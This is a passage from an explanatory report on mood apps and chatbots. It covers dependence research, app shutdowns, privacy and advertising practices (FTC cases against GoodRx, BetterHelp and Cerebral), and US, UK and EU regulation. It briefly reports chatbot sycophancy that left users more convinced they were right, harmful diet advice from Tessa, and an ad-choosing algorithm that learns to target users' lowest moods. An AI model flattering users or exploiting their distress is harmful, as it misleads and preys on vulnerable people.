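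The trial did not measure coping skill. Its closest measure was a questionnaire about feeling competent and free to make one's own choices. The two groups did not differ on it when the two weeks ended, but two weeks later the people who had stopped using AI for longer scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both feelings. They also reported using AI less by then. Perhaps they had regained some confidence by doing things for themselves, though these were mostly work tasks rather than coping with bad moods.

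The Mexican trial of the app Mindsurf is a better test for mood software. At three months, the researchers randomly chose which women kept full access. If the app had eroded the women's ability to cope, those who lost full access should have fallen behind the others, and they did not. However, most of the women had stopped using the app by three months, so the result is weak evidence about people who open an app every night.

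### Building for less use

An activity recommender has an advantage over a chatbot on dependence, because following its advice to do something away from the screen, such as taking a walk or making a phone call, ends the session. With a chatbot, the conversation can itself become the activity.

Developers can limit dependence. The school app Alongside, which did well in Common Sense Media's tests, turns its chat off when a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours. Common Sense Media argues that a teenager who vents to a chatbot instead of sorting things out with a classmate is practising avoidance. Alison Darcy, the founder of the chatbot company Woebot Health, says in Good Good Good's *Woebot makes the case for AI therapy in new TED Talk* that the software asks the right questions and the user has to do "all of the work". If people use it that way, they practise a skill each time.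 A company could test this by checking whether long-term users need fewer questions.

Reminders to see other people are easy to add, but it is unclear how much they help. In the OpenAI and MIT experiment, the text version of ChatGPT mentioned the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15%, according to automated classifiers. Both rates were higher than for either voice version. Text users still ended up slightly lonelier than voice users who used it the same amount each day.

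Flourish is the strongest example against the fear that a wellbeing app must isolate its users. Loneliness fell faster among students with the app than among those on the waiting list, even though the app has streaks. However, the result is statistically fragile.

### When the app closes or changes

Relying on a helpful app is still risky if the company can withdraw it. In April 2025, Woebot Health emailed users that it would retire its app on 30 June. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that users could download their conversations until that date and that the company promised to anonymise account data after 31 July. Woebot had been running since 2017, so some people may have been talking to it for years. They had about two months to find something else, and their saved conversations could not replace the app's check-ins.

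Earkick's more than 250,000 users had no such notice before the app's removal in April 2026. The removal may have been temporary, since the App Store listing appears to have been online again in June. In that listing, Earkick advertises help "without waitlists, sign-ups, or judgment". Not requiring sign-ups protects privacy, but it also means the company can't email users to tell them the app is closing. It could still put a message inside the app while the app works.

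Sometimes closing an app is the responsible choice. Fortune's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) describes a founder who closed Yara AI after deciding that it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. Losing the app could also be hardest for those people.

An update to a chatbot can affect users in much the same way as its closure. Kelly and colleagues (2026) warn in *JMIR AI* that abrupt changes in what a therapeutic chatbot can do may harm users, who may grieve for a lost source of support and connection. They extend the warning to general chatbots, because many people already use these for mental health support. A company that replaces its model to improve coding may not know that it has also changed how the chatbot talks to someone who uses it every night. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users distressed by outages and adjustments to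 companion apps, but call the reports circumstantial. Their own finding, that sadness rose sharply as access was about to end, came from people who had used the chatbot for only a month.

Developers could reduce the shock by announcing changes early, letting users keep the old version for a while, and giving users who leave a list of what helped them. Most people would find an entry like "Walks on Sunday evenings, average gain 1.5 points" more useful than a transcript.

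### A trial that would measure dependence

A trial could recruit people who have used a mood app at least weekly for six months and randomly assign them to continue or to stop for eight weeks. The comparison group should pause for one day, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, so that both groups experience stopping. Before assignment, researchers should ask everyone how much they would have to be paid to give up the app, as a measure of attachment. They should also count the people who refuse at any price, because the trial would miss them.

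The researchers would need to collect mood ratings themselves, by text message, because people who stop using the app also stop rating their mood in it. They could then measure coping by how long a person takes to return to their usual mood after a low rating, and by what the person does in the meantime. They would also need to record depression scores and hours spent with other people.

A third group, randomly assigned to go without the app from the beginning, would let researchers distinguish helpful use from lost skill. The trial would therefore have to start with new users and run for most of a year.

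| What happens to people who stop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They do as well as people who continue | No dependence, or no remaining benefit |
| They do worse for a week or two, then recover | Attachment or habit, with a withdrawal that passes |
| They stay worse than people who continue, and level with people who never started | The app was helping |
| They stay worse than people who never started | Lost coping skill |
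| They see more of other people and feel less lonely | The app was displacing people |

Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 710 people per group by the 16/d² rule, or 2,130 for three groups. If a quarter drop out, the trial has to start with about 2,840. Harm confined to a few users would be much harder to find. If stopping made one user in ten worse by half a standard deviation and left the rest unchanged, the average difference would be 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial would need 6,400 people per group. Recruiting extra people from the heaviest users and those who asked the highest price would be more practical.

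Researchers who asked some users to stop using the app would have to let anyone in difficulty return to it at once and have a clinician follow up. People who go back early should stay in the analysis as part of the group that stopped, since dropping them would remove the most dependent users from the results. The share who go back, and how soon they do, are also measures of dependence.

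## Who can see and use the data about a user's mind?

Someone who uses a mood app every Sunday for a year gives its maker 52 pairs of ratings, a list of the activities they tried and perhaps notes on why they felt bad. A therapist's file might contain much the same facts, but the law usually protects that file better, and the app's record can spread much more widely.

### The path of one entry

Suppose the Sunday-evening user rates their mood 3 and adds a note: "Row with my sister again. Can't face work." Most mental health apps send the data they collect from the phone to a remote server for analysis, according to *Personalizing Digital Mental Health Tools Without Overstepping*, an article from The Decision Lab, a behavioural science consultancy. Employees may be able to read the note there, and so may contractors who store the data.

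A second copy can go straight from the phone to other companies. Developers often build in tracking tools, ready-made code that counts visits and measures whether advertisements work. A tool may send only the fact that this phone opened an exercise for low mood at 7.04 pm, but an advertiser can learn a good deal from that. Cerebral, which sells mental health care online, used such tools on its website and apps. According to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the tools passed on the personal data of nearly 3.2 million people.

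If the software is a chatbot, the company may use the note to train a later model, and deleting the note does not undo the training. People may also read it. Google has human reviewers check some conversations with its Gemini chatbot and keeps the reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that outside contractors review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

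A company can expose patients' data without being hacked. The FTC says former employees of the telehealth company Cerebral could still open patients' records for much of 2021, and that a faulty login system showed some patients the diagnoses of others. The company also sent more than 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnoses.

Courts can demand the data too. Google says it will process Gemini conversations to meet legal requests from governments. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case that had nothing to do with the users.

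Finally, the company may be sold or fail. The chatbot site Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). American bankruptcy law lets a court approve a sale of customer data even if the company's privacy policy ruled one out, after a hearing and the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. Character.AI's conversations may never be sold, but its users would not make that decision.

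### What harmless-looking data can reveal

A basic mood recommender needs only the activity it suggested and the user's mood ratings before and after. Developers collect more data so that the software can time its suggestions or ask fewer questions, and most of this extra data could reveal other things about the user.

| Data | Why a mood recommender might use it | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
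| Mood ratings with times | To learn which suggestions work | Which days, people and events upset the user most |
| Sleep | To suggest an earlier night | Shift work, a new baby, the start of a manic episode |
| Location | To suggest something nearby | Visits to a clinic, a church or a lover |
| Movement | To suggest a walk after a day indoors | Injury or illness |
| Typing speed and errors | To guess at tiredness without asking | Drinking, or a tremor |
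| Notes and chats | To fit the advice to the problem | The sister's secrets as well as the user's |

Guesses of this kind are often wrong, as the tests of mood-reading software showed, but they can still be worth money to advertisers. By the earlier calculation, a million advertisements aimed at sad people this way would reach 260,000 low moments, compared with 200,000 by chance. The software would be wrong about most of the individuals, which is a serious problem for a clinician but a minor one for an advertiser. An app with a mood slider doesn't need to guess, because its users report their moods directly.

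Companies already infer personal facts from how people use their software. OpenAI, for example, estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as when they use it and what topics they discuss, so that it can avoid showing advertisements to children (OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*).

Removing names from an app's records protects users less than it seems to. Suppose an app has a million users who each open it once a day, at times spread evenly over 1,000 waking minutes, and the company shares records that include the times but not the names. Any other user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given time. Someone who knows when a friend opened the app on two days would expect one other user to match both times (1,000,000 ÷ 1,000²). With three known times, the expected number falls to 0.001, so a matching record almost certainly belongs to the friend. Real users cluster in the evening,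 so identifying someone would take a few more times. The Decision Lab describes a test of 27 leading mental health apps, most of which carried this kind of risk because outsiders could link pieces of data into a profile and infer a diagnosis.

### What users get in return

In the UK trial of chatbot advice, giving the chatbot personal data led about one more person in 24 to follow its advice, but there is little evidence that such data improves the advice. The trial used only demographic details and questionnaire answers, so it does not justify tracking people's sleep and location for months.

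A few sensitive facts about a user may be more useful than many ordinary ones. If an app asks at sign-up whether the user has ever had an eating disorder, it can withhold advice about counting calories. That answer is more private than a step count, but the app does not need to share it with anyone.

### Selling to people by mood

A record of what lifts someone's mood also shows when they feel worst and what brings relief. If a company uses a contextual bandit to choose advertisements instead of activities, and to maximize purchases instead of mood ratings, the algorithm learns when each user is easiest to sell to. Suppose a user buys from 6 in 100 offers after rating their mood 3 or lower, and from 2 in 100 on better days. The algorithm will show more offers when the user's mood is low, even if nobody designed it to exploit sadness. A campaigner or a fraudster could similarly use the record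 to learn whether someone responds better to reassurance or to jokes.

The FTC has accused two health companies of using information about people's treatment to target advertisements. It alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, gave Facebook its users' email addresses and the fact that they had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. It also alleged that GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and online medical visits, compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines and showed them related advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These practices are cruder than timing advertisements to a user's low mood, which neither case describes.

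ChatGPT's advertising, which began in February 2026, has the three parts such a system would need: a situation, an action and a reward. The situation is the current conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats and memory. The action is the advertisement, which OpenAI chooses by its expected relevance and results. The reward is the data about purchases that OpenAI's privacy policy lets advertisers send it, as the trade publication PPC Land reports in *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*.

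OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never conversations. Its *Ad policies* (2026) rule out advertisements in conversations that show mental distress, grief, loneliness or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. To enforce that rule, the company's software has to identify the vulnerable users it is meant to protect. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether a conversation about loneliness on Sunday could influence the advertisement beside a request for holiday ideas on Monday.

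Filtering by topic can also miss health information. Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in December 2025, and says it does not use health topics for this (Meta, 2025). It gives the example of a chat about hiking, which might lead to advertisements for hiking boots. If a user took up hiking because a chatbot suggested it for low mood, their chats about hiking could still be used for advertising.

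### The rules in the United States

The main American health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who bill electronically, but few consumer apps (Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*). It therefore usually protects a therapist's note that a user is depressed, but not the user's own entry in a wellness app.

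Health data can also lose legal protection when it moves from a doctor to an app. ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT, lets American adults connect their medical records. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) points out that information there doesn't have the protection it has with a doctor. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that each company outside HIPAA sets its own rules.

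The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) covers part of the gap. Since July 2024 its definitions have expressly included apps that track sleep, fitness or mental health, if they can draw information from more than one source. A mood slider that also reads the phone's calendar would probably qualify, because the FTC gives the example of a blood sugar app that reads the calendar. A "breach" includes the company itself sharing health data without the user's authorisation. The company must then tell the people affected within 60 days. It must also tell the FTC and, in larger cases, the media.

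The rule mainly requires disclosure, so a company can still share data with permission. The FTC does not accept a line buried in a long privacy policy as permission. One dissenting commissioner argued that the agency had stretched the law by treating app developers as health care providers, and asked whether a petrol station that sold painkillers through its loyalty app would count. The commissioner accepted that the older rule covered GoodRx, which received data from pharmacies. If a court agreed with the commissioner, an app that held only its users' own ratings could fall outside the rule.

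The FTC can also act against companies that break their privacy promises. It has settled three prominent cases over health data.

| Company and date | What it shared, according to the FTC | With whom | What it agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, February 2023 | Prescriptions and health conditions | Facebook, Google, Criteo, Branch and Twilio | $1.5 million penalty |
| BetterHelp, March 2023 | Email addresses, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) and answers to a health questionnaire | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | $7.8 million, for partial refunds |
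| Cerebral, April 2024 | Names, contact details, medical and prescription histories | Companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok | $2 million of a $10 million penalty, the rest suspended because it could not pay; nearly $5.1 million in refunds over its cancellation practices |

All three companies offered access to clinicians, so clinical oversight evidently does not keep data from advertisers. GoodRx displayed a seal that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA.

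The payments were small compared with the size of the businesses. The FTC says BetterHelp's use of the data helped it win tens of thousands of paying customers. At its lowest price of $60 a week, 20,000 customers would bring in $7.8 million, the amount of its settlement, in six and a half weeks, before counsellors' pay. Cerebral's $2 million penalty was about 63 cents per person whose data it shared.

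The other terms of the FTC's final order against BetterHelp may matter more. They ban the company from sharing health data for advertising, limit how long it can keep data, and require it to tell the firms that received health data to delete it. When the FTC proposed the order, each later violation could cost up to $50,120. Such orders bind only the company that signed them. In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it sent health data to Meta and Snap, which the company denied (Levine, 2026, *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap*).

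Utah has gone further for chatbots. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type or their identifiable health information, with exceptions such as sharing with a user's own health provider. Contractors who need the data to run the service must follow HIPAA's privacy rules. Suppliers may not use what a person types to choose which products to advertise. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation, so sharing the data of 1,000 people could bring $2.5 million in fines if each user counted as a separate violation.

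The law covers chatbots that generate their own replies and that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It exempts apps that offer only scripted output, such as guided meditations, so it would not protect the Sunday-evening user's ratings if the app chose from a prewritten menu. The law also allows the supplier to use a person's messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so an offer to upgrade could appear on the evening the person feels worst.

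### The rules in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts information about physical or mental health in a special category that no company may process unless an exception applies. A consumer app usually needs the user's explicit consent, which the user can withdraw. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information also belongs in this category if someone can infer a sensitive fact from it, so sleep or movement data that a company uses to estimate depression would probably qualify. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

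Some products reach Europe late or not at all. Meta's use of AI conversations for advertising did not at first apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Fortune's *Meta to use users AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025)). OpenAI initially left the European Economic Area and Switzerland out of personalised ads, and did not offer ChatGPT Health there or in the UK, according to its help page *What is ChatGPT Health*. Europeans had more privacy in these cases but went without a tool that some would have found useful.

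### Promises and practice

Audits have found large gaps between companies' privacy policies and what they do. The Decision Lab cites a review of 36 apps for depression and quitting smoking, which found that 29 sent data to advertising networks such as Google's and Facebook's, but only 12 disclosed it. In the test of 27 mental health apps, 24 had privacy policies that required college-level reading skills, and only three developers confirmed that they had formally assessed the privacy risks. Both audits took place before general chatbots became popular, and apps may have improved since.

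Audits of this kind can also miss transfers, because researchers usually record what the phone sends out. When GoodRx uploaded its customer lists to Facebook in 2019, the data would have come from the company, so no test of a user's phone could have detected the upload.

The largest chatbot companies now differ a good deal in their stated policies.

| Chatbot | Do conversations influence advertisements? | Other uses and storage |
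|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free and Go plans, but OpenAI shows none beside chats about mental health | Chats in the Health space do not train OpenAI's models; users can opt out for other chats |
| Gemini | No | Chats may improve Google's models unless the user turns off a setting |
| Claude | No | Chats train models only if the user allows it; Anthropic then keeps them for five years |
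| Meta AI | Yes, except on topics such as health, religion and politics | Chats also influence which posts and videos people see |

Fortune reports that Meta's users cannot opt out. Privacy policies can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises seven sets of changes between December 2024 and July 2026, most of them minor. Google promises to tell Gemini users clearly if it starts using their chats for advertising.

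### Which remedies would help

The most thorough protection for a menu-based app is to keep the data on the phone, because a company that never receives the ratings can't leak them, sell them or hand them to a court. The calculations are small enough for a phone. LogMe, the Indian students' app, had 103 feasible pairings of activity and suggestion. Counting successes and failures for each pairing, separately for three kinds of social company, takes 618 numbers, or about 2.5 kilobytes. Data from the strongest chatbots is harder to protect this way because they run on company servers.

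The drawback is that the company can't pool results across users, as StayWell's researchers recommend. Phones could instead send deliberately unreliable answers. Asked whether a walk helped, each phone tells the truth three times in four, at random, and otherwise reports the opposite. If 60% of users were helped, the company receives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% yes answers. It can work backwards to the true figure:

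(0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.60

If a phone randomizes a user's answers before sending them, no single answer proves much about that person. But the company then needs about four times as many users for the same precision as with unrandomized answers. If the phone answers the same question every day with fresh randomness, the errors average out and reveal the true answer. The Decision Lab warns that small developers may lack the money and expertise to build such systems.

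The Decision Lab suggests keeping data for 30 to 90 days by default. With a 30-day limit, a leak would expose about 30 daily entries per user, compared with 1,826 under a five-year limit. The app could no longer show that a user gets worse every winter, but it could keep a summary such as "walks help" after deleting the notes. Retention limits do not remove copies that partners already hold.

With separate consent, users decide one by one whether their data can be used to run the service, to train models and for advertising. This is better than a single "I agree", but tired or anxious people have to make careful choices, and most people accept the default. Refusing can also restrict access. ChatGPT's free users can turn off advertisements if they accept lower message limits, which could cut off someone who needs to talk at length on a bad night. Paying for a higher plan avoids both the advertisements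 and the lower limits, but many people use chatbots because they can't afford a therapist.

A ban on using mood data for advertising does not depend on the user reading anything. It removes the main reason to share the data and directly addresses selling to users based on their mood. To work, it would have to cover apps with scripted suggestions and a company's advertisements for its own upgrades, both of which Utah exempts. Developers would have to replace the lost income, for instance by selling in bulk to institutions, as Mindsurf's maker does.

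Privacy can conflict with safety. The Dartmouth team was able to step in 28 times during the Therabot trial because it was reading the conversations. If an app keeps everything on the phone, nobody can step in that way. One compromise is for the phone to apply the warning rule itself. After seven low ratings in a row, it could ask whether to send a summary to a clinician or friend whom the user chose at sign-up. Nothing would leave the phone without the user's agreement, but a person in serious trouble might well say no.

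## What do the law and regulators require?

Privacy law limits what a company does with a user's mood ratings, but it does not address whether the company's suggestions work. Medical-device rules do, but they apply only if the maker's claims make the product a device.

### One breathing exercise, four claims

Suppose an app suggests a two-minute breathing exercise whenever a user rates their mood 3 or lower. In the United States, a federal statute excludes software from the definition of a device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the statute. The table applies that guidance to versions of the app that differ only in their advertised claim.

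| The maker's claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Unwind after a long day" | Wellness product | The FDA lists relaxation as a general wellness use |
| "Reduce stress" | Wellness product | The FDA lists stress management too |
| "As part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Probably a wellness product | The FDA accepts this wording if experts generally accept that the habit helps people with the condition |
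| "Treats anxiety" | Medical device | The FDA gives "helps treat an anxiety disorder" as an example of a claim that is not a wellness claim |

The third claim comes close to naming an illness, but the maker would not need to run a trial of its own app. Published research or a statement from a professional body about the healthy habit would be enough. The FDA's examples include a sleep and exercise tracker for people living with anxiety and an app that coaches breathing techniques for people living with migraine.

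The fourth claim makes the same code a device. Its maker may then have to register with the FDA, submit the app for review before selling it, follow manufacturing quality rules and report injuries. Injury reports would help fill the gap in evidence about harm, because makers of wellness products don't have to tell the FDA when a user gets worse.

A wellness product must also be low risk. The FDA excludes products that pierce the skin, are implanted or use technology that could endanger people unless specific controls are in place. That last criterion might cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but the FDA's examples of such technology are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and nerve stimulators, and the guidance does not mention AI. The FDA's examples of low-risk products include an app that records food and warns users about unhealthy eating. Most people could use such an app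 safely, but Tessa's advice about calories showed how similar advice might harm someone with an eating disorder.

The FDA's wellness guidance may also discourage makers from screening for illness. In a passage mainly about wearables, the FDA lets a wellness product suggest that seeing a professional may help, as long as the message doesn't name a disease, call the result abnormal or use a clinical threshold. After several low mood ratings, an app could say, "It might help to talk to someone." But if it gave users the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, every month and referred anyone who scored 10 or more, it would be using a clinical threshold and could lose its wellness status for adding a sensible safeguard.

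### What the FDA has authorised

GAO, which found that the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, adds that two companies advertise an FDA designation that allows faster review of their chatbots for narrow medical uses, but the designation does not guarantee authorisation. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September, none of them generative AI for a mental health condition, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*

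The FDA has cleared several prescription programs that do not use generative AI. In 2020 it authorised EndeavorRx to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista to treat the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, alongside care from a clinician. An opinion piece in Reason (2025) names two others, Rejoyn and DaylightRx, which their makers market as treatments for diagnosed conditions.

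FDA rules require hazard analysis, software testing, suitable labelling and well-controlled clinical trials for existing software of this kind. The rules cover products that people use alongside their usual care, so these programs don't replace a clinician the way an unsupervised mood recommender does.

### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair excluded general AI tools from the discussion, although these are the tools most people use. The FDA described a hypothetical therapy device and asked how the committee's view would change as the clinician's role shrank.

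| Version of the device | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription therapy for adults with depression who are not seeing a therapist | Could widen access, but needs strong trials, monitoring after release and clinician oversight at first |
| Sold over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Sold over the counter, and diagnoses depression itself | Much riskier, because current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
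| Sold over the counter, and diagnoses and treats several conditions linked to sadness | The riskiest |

The committee wanted continuous clinician oversight for children and adolescents, even when the device was prescribed. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that members seemed shocked by some of the FDA's questions.

The committee also asked for trials that compare a device with something better than a waiting list and measure how well people function and how many emergencies the software misses. Such trials would fix some of the main weaknesses of the app trials but would be expensive. Public Citizen wants at least two randomised trials before any approval, according to its newsletter article *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026). Two trials, each with two groups and able to detect an effect of 0.15, would need about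 2,840 people in total.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026, covers generative AI devices of all kinds. It states that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. MedTech Dive reports that the paper ranks software that only gives information as the lowest risk, software that tells people to take a specific action as higher, and software that acts alone as the highest. An app that tells users to take a ten-minute walk would fall in the middle group, but only if the app were a medical device.

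The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Moen notes that the FDA also plans guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments but has set no date.

### The state bans

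*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states, but their laws forbid different things. The table combines summaries from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), and the digital health publication DHInsights (2026).

| State | What the law forbids | In force from |
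|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Presenting AI as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor; offering AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Offering therapy, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | August 2025 |
| Vermont | Offering mental health services to the public, including through AI, unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study | June 2026 |
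| Tennessee | Advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Maine | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists | August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Offering therapy, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | January 2027 (Moen gives June 2026) |

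Fines can reach $15,000 per violation in Nevada and $10,000 in Illinois. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *6 states regulating AI in mental health* reports that Tennessee's penalty is $5,000 and that people can also sue under its law. Maine treats a violation as an unfair trade practice.

Everyday mood advice is probably legal in Tennessee as long as the app does not present itself as a professional. It is probably legal in Nevada too, because suggesting a walk does not require a licence. A chatbot that takes users through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy might not be legal. The phrase "specifically programmed" in Nevada's law also seems to exclude general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers did not design them for therapy.

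The Illinois law is harder to apply. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health, and improving mental health is more or less the purpose of a mood recommender. But the law exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A menu of breathing exercises probably qualifies. A chatbot that spends half an hour discussing the user's row with a sister and then recommends a phone call is less clearly exempt. Public Citizen's newsletter says it is also unclear whether the law bars brief check-ups by AI.

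Other states allow these chatbots but regulate how they behave. Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks. Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). These laws commonly require providers to tell users they are talking to AI, have a procedure for crises and protect minors. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

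Such rules can apply whether or not a company uses the word "therapy", but they may not cover every product. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

### The United Kingdom

British medical device rules also start from the maker's intended purpose. Software with a medical purpose needs a conformity mark before it goes on sale. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare that they meet the rules themselves, while higher-risk devices need a check by an independent body. A breathing app that promises only relaxation normally needs no mark.

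Users are left to do much of the checking themselves for products outside the device rules. In 2026 the MHRA published free advice listing five things to look for when choosing a digital mental health product, including what it claims to do, who it is for and the evidence behind it. A user can easily check the first two, but judging the evidence is harder because it means checking whether a result came from a study with a comparison group.

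On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) opened the AI in Mental Health Airlock, a testing scheme for companies that apply to join. Regulators will work with developers, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness to find out what evidence and safeguards AI mental health products need. The scheme may help careful makers work out how to show that a chatbot is safe. It does not authorise any product or change the law, so makers that don't join have no new duties.

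### The European Union

The EU's medical device rules also depend on a product's intended purpose. Its AI Act adds rules that can also apply to wellness products and general chatbots. Three parts of the Act matter most for mood software.

The first is a ban on manipulation, in force since 2 February 2025. It covers AI that uses deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation with similar results. An app that timed its upgrade offers for the evenings when a user felt worst might break these rules. However, a regulator would have to show actual or likely significant harm, and low mood by itself is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. A streak counter for daily breathing exercises would be very hard to bring under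 the ban.

The Act also restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Since the same date in 2025, employers and schools have been allowed to use it only for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not give staff a wristband that inferred sadness from their pulse just to promote wellbeing. The definition does not cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words, or a mood slider.

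The EU AI Act allows emotion recognition in consumer products but classes it as high risk, which brings duties on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Disclosure prevents one kind of deception but doesn't improve the advice. In the sycophancy experiments, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot could still come away more convinced that they were right.

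### Should the rules follow the claim or the function?

Rules based on a product's claims are fairly easy to apply because regulators can check its advertising. They also leave harmless products alone. The Reason article argues that it makes sense to hold products like Rejoyn to a higher standard than wellness chatbots, which do not claim to treat any condition. At the FDA meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that current guidance already deals with the main risks of wellness products. Misleading claims can themselves do harm. GAO reports experts' concern that references to therapeutic techniques lead users to expect care comparable to a professional's.

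The weakness of rules based on a product's claims is that its maker can change the claims and keep the product. Earkick at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, but adopted the word after users began using it in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). In September 2025 the company dropped therapy and medical terms. Its co-founder Karin Andrea Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy", and the company had not limited access in the state.

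One company's changes of wording show how easy it is to rename a product, but renaming may still affect users. If people with serious depression avoid an app that no longer calls itself a therapist, or trust it less, a ban on the word protects some of them. None of the trials covered here gave people the same chatbot under two different names, so the size of that protection is unknown.

General chatbots are a bigger problem for claim-based rules because their makers need not make any claim about mental health. In a comment to the FDA, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) of the research institute Data & Society argue that language models "regularly function as mental health tools" and that this complicates the idea of intended use. Most users in the Mental Health UK poll named a general chatbot, which supports their argument. Diana Zuckerman, who heads an American health research centre,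 told the FDA committee that wellness and treatment overlap, and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

Stricter device rules could make this worse if they apply only to companies that say openly what their product is for. Woebot's founder attributed the closure of its app largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Slingshot AI blocked Illinois users from Ash after the state's ban, while general chatbots stayed available there. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among other businesses, predicts in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly set rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

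Motivista's clearance, however, shows that a company can meet the existing rules, at least for a program with a narrow medical use. Common Sense Media's tests also found serious failures in Wysa, a purpose-built app, so losing specialist products would not always mean losing careful ones. It is also unclear whether users who moved to ChatGPT would be worse off, since the small pilot trial found no significant difference between it and a therapy chatbot.

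Regulating software by what it does would stop makers from avoiding rules by renaming their products, but the law would need a workable definition of the function. A rule for any software that suggests ways to feel better would also cover meditation recordings, recipe apps and a chatbot that tells a tired user to go to bed. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), by Virginia's legislative staff, recommends laws that target chatbots' design features instead of their content. For mood software, such a law could require every chatbot with more than a certain number of users to recognise a crisis, refer the person to help and report serious harms, whatever its maker calls it. The companion chatbot laws already contain the first two duties. The third would extend to wellness products a duty that medical device makers already have.

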